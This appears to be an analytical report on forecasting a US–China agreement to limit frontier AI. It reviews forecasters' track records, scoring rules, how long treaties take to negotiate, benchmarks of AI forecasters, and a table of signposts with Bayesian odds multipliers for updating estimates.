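The share of expectations that came true, 5 in 9 (56%), depends on which expectations are counted, so it could rise or fall without any new evidence about how governments behave. Adding ten forecasts, one for each year from 2016 to 2025, that the United States and China would not conclude an AI treaty that year would raise the share to 15 in 19 (79%), because all ten would be correct. Adding ten petitions with missed deadlines instead would lower it to 5 in 19 (26%).

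The results also depend on the choice of milestone. The Council of Europe's row counts as a success because it concerns signatures. It would look like a failure if it used the Secretary General's hope for quick ratification, since the convention is still not in force. Leaving out rows without a due date also makes the record look better, because the 2015 letter and the OpenAI proposal both concern things that have not happened.

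The three failures are more informative than the overall score, but they don't show that shared limits are impossible. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, there would still be a 34% chance that all three failed (0.7³). But the attempts weren't independent. All three needed support from Washington and had deadlines under the same administration, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence about American policy than to three about diplomacy in general.

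## How well forecasters have done on treaties and other diplomatic outcomes

Forecasters' track records are a better guide to how far to trust a 9% forecast from Metaculus than campaigners' missed deadlines are. Most of these records cover world politics in general, because few questions about treaties have resolved.

### The ACE tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, held a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university teams and a control group estimated the probabilities of hundreds of geopolitical events, usually months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question, in September 2011, was who would become president of Russia in 2012.

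The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by recruiting thousands of volunteers and combining their answers. It beat the control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. After each year, it put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, the original superforecasters, in teams. About 70% of the superforecasters stayed in the top group the next year, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers were about events 100 days away.

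These results are a good reason to trust a skilled crowd on whether Washington and Beijing will hold another round of AI talks by next summer, but a much weaker reason to trust one on what will happen by 2035. One ACE question was whether Britain would announce by the end of 2012 that it intended to leave the European Union. A forecast of 1% would have scored almost perfectly. Britain voted to leave three and a half years later, but the tournament had no way to reward forecasters who expected that.

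### Forecasts over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

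| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Even 25 years ahead, forecasters were more accurate than a rule of always predicting no change. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Border specialists gave 37% to the border changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, and they were no more accurate than other forecasters.

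An AI treaty is probably more like a border change than a nuclear weapons programme. A nuclear weapons programme depends mainly on one government and takes years of visible work that specialists can recognise. Border changes and treaties usually come from several governments fighting or bargaining, and any of them can change its mind. If the comparison holds, the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey may have little advantage over Metaculus volunteers. But the study was small, and its designers chose questions on which they thought forecasters had a fair chance. The answer scale also had no options between 0 and 10%, so nearly two-thirds of the answers were zero.

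If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years, then at a constant rate it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of happening within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates for later deadlines too little. Forecasters on the Metaculus question about whether the United States and China will be party to an AI treaty may be making the same mistake, since the yearly rate implied by their forecasts halves after 2030 for no obvious reason.

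### The 2022 existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

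Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that predicted recent trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule. For treaties, that rule means always predicting no agreement, so a forecaster has to do quite well to be more useful than the rule.

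Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will also misjudge anything that depends on it, including when a treaty arrives, though their forecasts could be too early or too late. Participants' scores don't help much in deciding whose long-range views to believe, because those who did best on the resolved questions were as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the rest.

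### Forecasts of actual agreements

The pandemic agreement is the best-documented test of forecasting on a treaty. Governments set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and wanted a text ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2024. Metaculus' *Will the Pandemic Agreement be approved at the May 2024 World Health* (2024) opened 18 days before the assembly began, and its 45 forecasters put the chance of approval at 37%. The negotiators did not finish in time. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, a committee of the assembly approved the agreement a year later by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it the next day.

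On 1 June, the 2024 assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, an existing binding instrument (The Independent Panel, *No time to gamble*, 2024). A question about "new binding rules on pandemics" would therefore have resolved yes, even though the question about the agreement resolved no.

Forecasters have also answered questions about a nuclear deal with Iran, a trade deal between the United States and China, and an end to the war in Ukraine. The table includes results from Metaculus' *Will at least 10 countries ratify a new international treaty* (2022), RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* (2025) and Good Judgment Open's *When will Russia and Ukraine sign or announce an agreement*. The trade question (2025) is also from Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's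 project.

| Event | Platform | Forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic agreement approved in May 2024 | Metaculus | 37% | No |
| Pandemic treaty before 2025, if a new health emergency came in 2024 | Metaculus | 3% | No |
| Ten countries ratify a pandemic treaty before 2025 | Metaculus | 0.2% | No |
| New US–Iran nuclear deal before August 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | No |
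| Russia–Ukraine agreement, January–June 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 1% | No |
| Russia–Ukraine agreement, April–July 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 4% | No |
| US–China trade agreement or joint statement before 25 July 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 51% | Yes |

The seven probabilities add up to 0.97, so the forecasters collectively expected about one agreement, and one happened. They showed no noticeable lean towards or against agreement, but seven forecasts are far too few to rule out a bias, and the total depends mostly on two of them.

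Most of the low probabilities were also easy to get right, because they are final forecasts, recorded just before a question closed, when the answer was often obvious. By the time the Iran question closed, the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists a final forecast of 0% for a ceasefire in Ukraine in the first quarter of 2025, recorded long after that quarter had ended. Forecasts made a year before each deadline would be a much better test.

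Only the trade question had a positive result, and it also required the least, since a joint statement was enough. Similarly, the US–China talks on AI produced statements within months but no limits.

### Late agreements and failed ones

The 37% for the pandemic agreement looks too high in hindsight, as does the 29% that Manifold traders gave a treaty on autonomous weapons less than two months before its deadline. In both cases people may have given too much weight to the deadline. But negotiators often settle the hardest points at the end, which makes a failing negotiation hard to tell from one about to succeed.

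The High Seas Treaty came out of closed-door talks that lasted more than 36 hours, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 February* (2023). Governments wanted a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that, with one day left at what should have been the final session, in Busan, some delegates felt the light at the end of the tunnel was "getting brighter". That session ended without a treaty, and so did the next one, in August 2025. An outside forecast of 37% isn't absurd if delegates in the building can't tell the outcome with a day to go.

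Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran missed target dates in July 2014, November 2014 and June 2015, then concluded the deal on 14 July 2015. A forecaster who trusted the deadlines would have been wrong three times, but one who ruled out a deal after the second miss would also have been wrong. The pandemic agreement was a year late, and the Council of Europe's negotiators finished their AI convention four months late. Governments do sometimes keep to a schedule, as when they adopted the Paris climate agreement in December 2015, the date they had set four years earlier. When a negotiation misses its deadline, it therefore makes more sense to push back the expected date than to sharply lower the chance of an eventual agreement.

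### How long treaties take

The durations of past negotiations give a base rate that doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting skill. Durations in this table start when governments first had a mandate to negotiate or announced that they would.

| Treaty | Mandate | Text agreed | In force | Time to agree text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 0.9 years |
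| New START (US–Russian nuclear arms) | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year |
| Nuclear test ban (CTBT) | January 1994 | September 1996 | No | 2.7 years |
| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | No | 3.4 years |
| High Seas Treaty | December 2017 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 5.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 8 years |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | None by August 2025 | No | – |
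| Inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention | September 1994 | Talks collapsed in 2001 | No | – |

If the United States and China gave negotiators a mandate on frontier AI today, a treaty would have four years to enter into force by the end of 2030. Two of the eight treaties, the landmine ban and New START, entered into force within four years of their mandates, which suggests a 25% chance. The rate is also 25% among the four arms negotiations that involved inspections, where only New START was that fast, and zero among the six negotiations in which both the United States and China took part. New START is the only one of the eight negotiated between two governments, so the rate for such talks is 100%.

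None of these classes is obviously the right one. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if six negotiations each had a 25% chance of meeting the mark, all six would miss it 18% of the time (0.75⁶). The 100% is weaker still, because the United States and Russia had been inspecting each other's arsenals for years before they negotiated New START. The list also makes diplomacy look more successful than it is, because people remember treaties better than failed talks. For example, governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but those negotiations have never properly begun.

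The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a substantive AI agreement. It is binding, bans a whole class of weapons, and has inspectors, and both the United States and China are parties. It took about 13 years from mandate to entry into force.

All eight negotiations also followed a decision to negotiate, which governments have not made for frontier AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States and China give negotiators a mandate by the end of 2027 and, if they do, a 25% chance that a treaty is in force within four years. The chance of a treaty by this route by the end of 2031 is then 20% × 25% = 5%.

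The pandemic agreement also suggests that an accident may not produce a treaty quickly. Covid-19 killed millions of people and frightened every government at once, yet governments took almost two years to agree on a mandate for negotiations and more than three further years to agree on a text. *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* (Moon, 2026) explains that they still could not sign the agreement in May 2026 because they had not finished an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them.

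### Why unlikely events are hard to score

Suppose 20 separate questions ask whether some agreement will happen, and each has a true chance of 5%. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 10%. On average, one agreement will happen. If exactly one does, their Brier scores are:

Always 1%: (0.99² + 19 × 0.01²) / 20 = 0.0491

Always 10%: (0.90² + 19 × 0.10²) / 20 = 0.0500

The scores are nearly the same, and a forecaster who always gives the correct 5% does hardly better, with 0.0475. Luck matters much more:

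| Agreements in 20 questions | Chance of this | Always 1% | Always 5% | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| One | 38% | 0.0491 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| Two | 19% | 0.0981 | 0.0925 | 0.0900 |

Suppose 20 independent treaty questions each have a 5% chance of ending in agreement. More than a third of the time, none will, and a forecaster who said 1% for each will score better than one who gave the correct 5%. The average gap in Brier score between forecasts of 1% and 10% would reach twice its standard error only after about 7,600 independent questions, which is more than will ever be asked about AI treaties.

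Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for events that would be disastrous to miss. For a stated probability f, the score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, and lower is better. With one agreement in 20 questions, the average score is 0.24 for always saying 1%, 0.20 for 5% and 0.22 for 10%, so the 1% forecaster now does worst. If no agreement happens, the 1% forecaster still does best, because no scoring rule can make up for a lack of outcomes.

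### AI systems as forecasters

*ForecastBench*, an ongoing test, compares AI forecasters with a group of superforecasters on questions that have not yet resolved. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), found the best language models well behind the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the leading model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

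In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Those questions are closer to treaty forecasting than the other half of the benchmark, which covers data series such as share prices.

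Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in 2024. The institute has to estimate how those people would do on today's questions, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. The objection is fair, but the AI systems have improved so fast that they would have to do badly in the new round for it to change the comparison much.

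A criticism that matters more for treaties is that entrants see the current market price before they answer the platform questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 entrants, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, and found that none clearly beat that price. Copying the price is a good strategy when it is well informed, but in a thinly traded market on an AI moratorium it would only repeat the market's distortions.

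It is also hard to find out how well AI systems forecast treaties in particular. Researchers could test them on hundreds of past negotiations, but a model's training text may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as its reason for doubting claims of superforecaster-level accuracy based on such tests. A fair test has to use negotiations that are still open, such as the autonomous weapons talks that run to 2028, so researchers have to wait for the results.

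## What the cases share, and which events should move the estimates

Most forecasts of an AI agreement can't be scored before 2029. Until then, forecasters can improve them only by watching for events that make an agreement more or less likely. Which events to watch depends on what kind of agreement people expect and how they think it would come about. The table compares the main forecasts, including those reported in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023).

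| Forecast | What counts as an agreement | Horizon | Probability | Assumed trigger | Role of the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, party (2025) | Treaty that controls or monitors AI development, binding on both | Before 2030 / 2035 | 16% / 25% | None | Both must join |
| Metaculus, signing (2025) | The same kind of treaty, signed by both | Before 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | 26% / 40% / 50% | None | Both must sign |
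| Metaculus, limits (2026) | Agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | None | Both must agree |
| AI Pathways (2023) | Signed treaty on openness about large training runs | By 2030 | 16% | None | Both must sign |
| CFR survey (2026) | Binding multilateral treaty with verification or enforcement | By 2035 | Words only | None | Neither is required |
| "Risk awareness" forecast (2023) | Verified ban on risky training runs | Before transformative AI | At least 40% for enough time | Alarm among policy elites | Both must join |
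| *AI 2027* (2025) | Treaty or deal that AIs negotiate | 2028 or 2029 | None given | Superintelligence | Both agree |
| Plan A (2026) | Verified halt to training | 2029 | 3–15% | Fear of losing control | US proposes, China accepts |
| Manifold moratorium market | Enforced halt to frontier training or deployment | End of 2033 | 23% | None | Needed in practice |

### Definitions and beliefs

Nearly all of these forecasts depend on the US and China. CFR's respondents saw a deal between the two as the most likely route, but CFR calls it "a dim prospect" given the state of relations. The crowd forecasts in the table put the chance of an agreement before 2030 at 26% at most. Neither *AI 2027* nor Plan A relies on ordinary UN diplomacy.

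Some of the differences disappear once the forecasts have the same starting point and deadline. From December 2026 to the end of 2029, constant hazard rates give about 12% for a treaty that binds both countries, 11% for an agreement to limit frontier AI and 8% for the AI Pathways treaty. The signing question is higher:

h = −ln(1 − 0.26) / 4.25 ≈ 0.071

P = 1 − exp(−0.071 × 3.1) ≈ 0.20

The need for ratification could account for much of the gap between 20% and 12%.

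Forecasts would still differ even if everyone used the same definition. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 thinks governments have only a few years to act, while someone who expects slower progress can imagine a treaty growing out of decades of smaller steps. Kokotajlo and Friedman disagree about whether American leaders would ever give up a lead. People also disagree about how governments respond to pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 44% of respondents thought large protests against AI would make governance more coherent, and 35% thought they would have little effect.

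One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to give two forecasters the same draft treaty, such as MIRI's, and ask each how likely it is to bind both countries by 2030. If their answers are still far apart, they disagree about the world and not just about what counts as a substantive agreement.

### Four routes to an agreement

Forecasters mostly have one of four routes in mind: a serious accident, a bargain between leaders, gradual institution-building, or alarm at fast progress. The routes can overlap, but each should produce different events before any treaty.

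After a serious accident, the first sign of progress toward an agreement would be both governments publicly blaming the same cause. They should then appoint negotiators within months, although they took almost two years to do so after Covid-19 began. The rogue AI incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of whether accidents lead to agreements. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the incidents made discussing the loss of human control critical, but that no one should expect a treaty. The two governments agreed on an incident channel but no limits. A disaster that killed many people might have a larger effect.

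A bargain between the two presidents could come with little warning. In May 1971, Washington and Moscow announced a breakthrough in their arms talks that Henry Kissinger had negotiated through a back channel, without the official American negotiators' knowledge. The first public sign of an AI bargain might be a concession on something else Beijing wants. According to BigGo Finance, the Shenzhen talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions, and the two sides agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January. This makes further bargaining easier, although Washington had just tightened controls on AI chips.

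Gradual institution-building should be the easiest route for outsiders to track. Officials would first agree on rules for incident alerts, then share testing methods, give notice of large training runs, and eventually negotiate limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. If this route is working, there should be a new published step every year or so.

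Alarm at fast progress should affect domestic policy first, because a government that fears its own companies' systems can restrict them on its own. Alarm may also make governments more willing to accept inspectors. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections, which gave an international body unprecedented control, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. No American or Chinese leader has publicly given a similar estimate for AI. Alarm could also make both countries race faster, so a leader's speech expressing fear is a much less reliable sign that an agreement is coming than a domestic restriction is.

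### What makes a good signpost

A signpost should be observable and have a date, so that people who disagree about the future can still agree on whether it happened. "Growing momentum for a treaty" is neither observable nor dated. Manifold's question about a shared US–China safety benchmark is a better model because it requires endorsement by cabinet-level officials or their direct deputies and lists eligible posts in each country, including the US secretary of commerce and the Chinese foreign minister.

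The event should also be much more likely if an agreement is coming than if it is not, and it should happen early enough to be useful. The signing of a treaty, for example, is almost conclusive evidence but comes too late to help with forecasting.

An event that meets all these conditions can still be a poor choice if it almost never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) accounted for this when measuring how informative different questions were. Researchers interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting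 platforms.

A popular question about restrictions on computing power reached only 0.13% of the maximum possible score, while one about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual reached 6.34%. The ranking would probably be different for a treaty, since a treaty would likely restrict computing power. The panel also had only eight people. But the study is a good reason not to choose signposts by how many forecasters they attract.

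### How Foretell turned scenarios into questions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a more systematic way of choosing questions for its Foretell project. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts with three scenarios for 2025. In one, "Domestic & Securitized", US-China tension has risen, the economy has worsened, and the AI industry relies more on defence funding.

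The scenario was too broad to forecast directly, so the researchers identified trends that would come before it, such as rising US–China tension, and chose things they could count for each one. For tension, these were trade between the two countries, American O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) issued to Chinese citizens, unfavourable public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

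For each measure, the researchers extended past data into the future and asked the crowd for its own forecast. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. The researchers divided the gap between the two forecasts by the width of the projection's confidence interval, so that a gap counted for less when the data usually varied a lot. They called the result the "trend departure". For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide:

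142 / 156 ≈ 0.9

The crowd expected tension to rise faster than the past trend, with an average trend departure of 0.6 across the four measures.

The trade forecast was badly wrong. Trade in goods between the two countries came to about $655 billion in 2021, according to US Census Bureau data, close to the projection of $647 billion. Relations were still poor that year, so trade would have been a misleading measure of tension even if the forecast had been perfect. The average also depends on how the measures are weighted. Page and colleagues note that giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth would raise it from 0.6 to 0.8. They advised against combining the trends into a single number for a whole scenario until they had more measures, because doing so would magnify such errors.

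For an AI treaty, the equivalent trends might be willingness to bargain, ability to verify, and political support at home. Forecasters could track them through the rank of officials at each dialogue, public spending on verification research, and votes in Congress. But many of the most important steps, such as appointing negotiators, have no trend to extend. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability after new evidence, is more useful for these.

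### How far one sign should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives an agreement a 20% chance. The forecaster also thinks that a certain sign appears in 60% of worlds where an agreement is coming and in 20% of worlds where it isn't. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have an agreement, and the sign appears in 12 of them. It also appears in 16 of the other 80. If the sign appears, the chance of an agreement is therefore:

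12 / (12 + 16) ≈ 43%

If the sign has not appeared by its deadline, 8 worlds with an agreement and 64 without one remain, so the estimate falls to 11%. Before the deadline, the forecaster should give the sign a 28% chance of appearing. The two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, then average 20%, the same as the original estimate. If the average were different, the forecaster should already have changed the original estimate.

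The strength of the sign is the ratio of 60% to 20%, which is 3. Multiplying the odds of an agreement by 3 gives the same answer more quickly. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to 69%. But signs are often related. If governments that appoint negotiators nearly always set up a technical group too, the group adds almost no information once the negotiators have been appointed.

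### Ten signposts

The table applies this method to a starting estimate of 11% for the chance that the United States and China agree to limit frontier AI by the end of 2029. Each row assumes its event happens in 2027. The multipliers are rough judgements.

| Event | Odds multiplied by | 11% becomes | State in early December 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments publish a mandate to negotiate limits | 5 | 38% | None | Talks may never properly begin |
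| A joint technical group on verification starts work | 3 | 27% | None announced | Experts may talk for years without a political decision |
| The US or China caps training at home | 2.5 | 24% | No cap announced | The rule may mainly be meant to hurt foreign rivals |
| The US offers looser chip controls in return for AI limits | 2 | 20% | No offer; controls tightened in November | The offer may be one that Beijing is sure to reject |
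| One government sends the other an incident alert | 1.5 | 16% | Channel agreed; no alert reported | Alerts can continue for years without limits |
| A president calls for human control of AI | 1.1 | 12% | Happens often | It costs nothing |
| The US tightens chip controls again | 0.8 | 9% | Last tightened on 16 November | It may be seeking leverage for a deal |
| An open model matches the best closed models | 0.7 | 8% | Close on some tasks | It may alarm governments into acting |
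| A round of the dialogue is missed | 0.6 | 7% | Unclear if November's round took place separately | A summit may have replaced it |
| No mandate by the end of 2027 | 0.45 | 5% | Still open | Talks may be secret |

The multiplier for a mandate is based on an assumed 60% chance that governments publish one in 2027 if there is an agreement by the end of 2029, and a 12% chance if there isn't. This implies a 17% chance of a mandate in 2027. If one appears, the chance of an agreement rises to 38%. That is higher than the 25% of past negotiations that produced a treaty in force within four years, but an agreement doesn't have to be in force to count here. The multiplier for no mandate follows from the same assumptions (40% divided by 88%), and should be closer to 1 for someone who expects a secret bargain like Kissinger's.

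The right multiplier for a verification group depends on what is preventing an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the main obstacle is political. Sceptics think governments would refuse monitoring that might leak trade secrets, and that the technology to prevent such leaks is not ready. If the sceptics are right, a joint group would be working on the main obstacle, and a multiplier of 3 may even be too low. If they are wrong, the group would mostly be a sign of goodwill, and the multiplier should be about 1.5. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War agreed on a system for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Five years later, their governments banned all but underground tests, partly because they still couldn't agree on inspections.

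A domestic rule is stronger evidence that a treaty is coming when the rule would also help verify it. For example, a government could require chips to record how customers use them. AI Pathways participants gave a 7% chance that firmware for tracking chip use would be compulsory by 2028, according to Aldred. By that standard, the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 should hardly move the estimate.

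Changes in chip controls are harder to interpret. Washington had licensed some chip sales to China, but the chips had still not shipped by mid-September, as Stan reported, so an announcement alone should not count as a concession. Before the May summit, a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Fudan University. Tighter controls usually mean that Washington is putting competition first, but they could also give China a reason to accept limits later, as in the AI Pathways story, so their multiplier is only slightly below 1.

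Releasing a top open model would make a bilateral agreement less useful, because many more groups could then build on the model. More than 65% of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents expected such a release to spread frontier capabilities.

The 11% starting point comes from a Metaculus estimate made in June, so it leaves out what has happened since. The tighter chip controls and the presidents' remarks would together lower it to just under 10% (11% × 0.8 × 1.1 ≈ 9.7%). The new incident channel is a small reason to raise it again, so 11% is still a reasonable place to start.

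### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and does not commit them to anything. A president's call for human control of AI is cheap talk, and so would be a 2027 G20 statement of principles that set no limits. Such statements are easy to observe and date, but governments make them whether or not an agreement is coming.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing wants to cooperate. In 2023, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button" on AI. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". These statements are good evidence that China is willing at least to discuss the subject. But officials have made similar statements for years, so another is almost no evidence that an agreement has come closer, and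 it would be more informative if they stopped.

Hostile statements can be equally weak evidence of what a government will do. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump's remark in July about the AI race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Two months later, the White House announced the dialogue with China. Officials can also understate what they have agreed. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the September summit, which produced the incident channel.

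A government's statements deserve more weight when it also gives something up. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a treaty. Two years later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting conventional weapons in Europe. A comparable step for AI would be one government letting the other's inspectors into a working data centre before any agreement required it.
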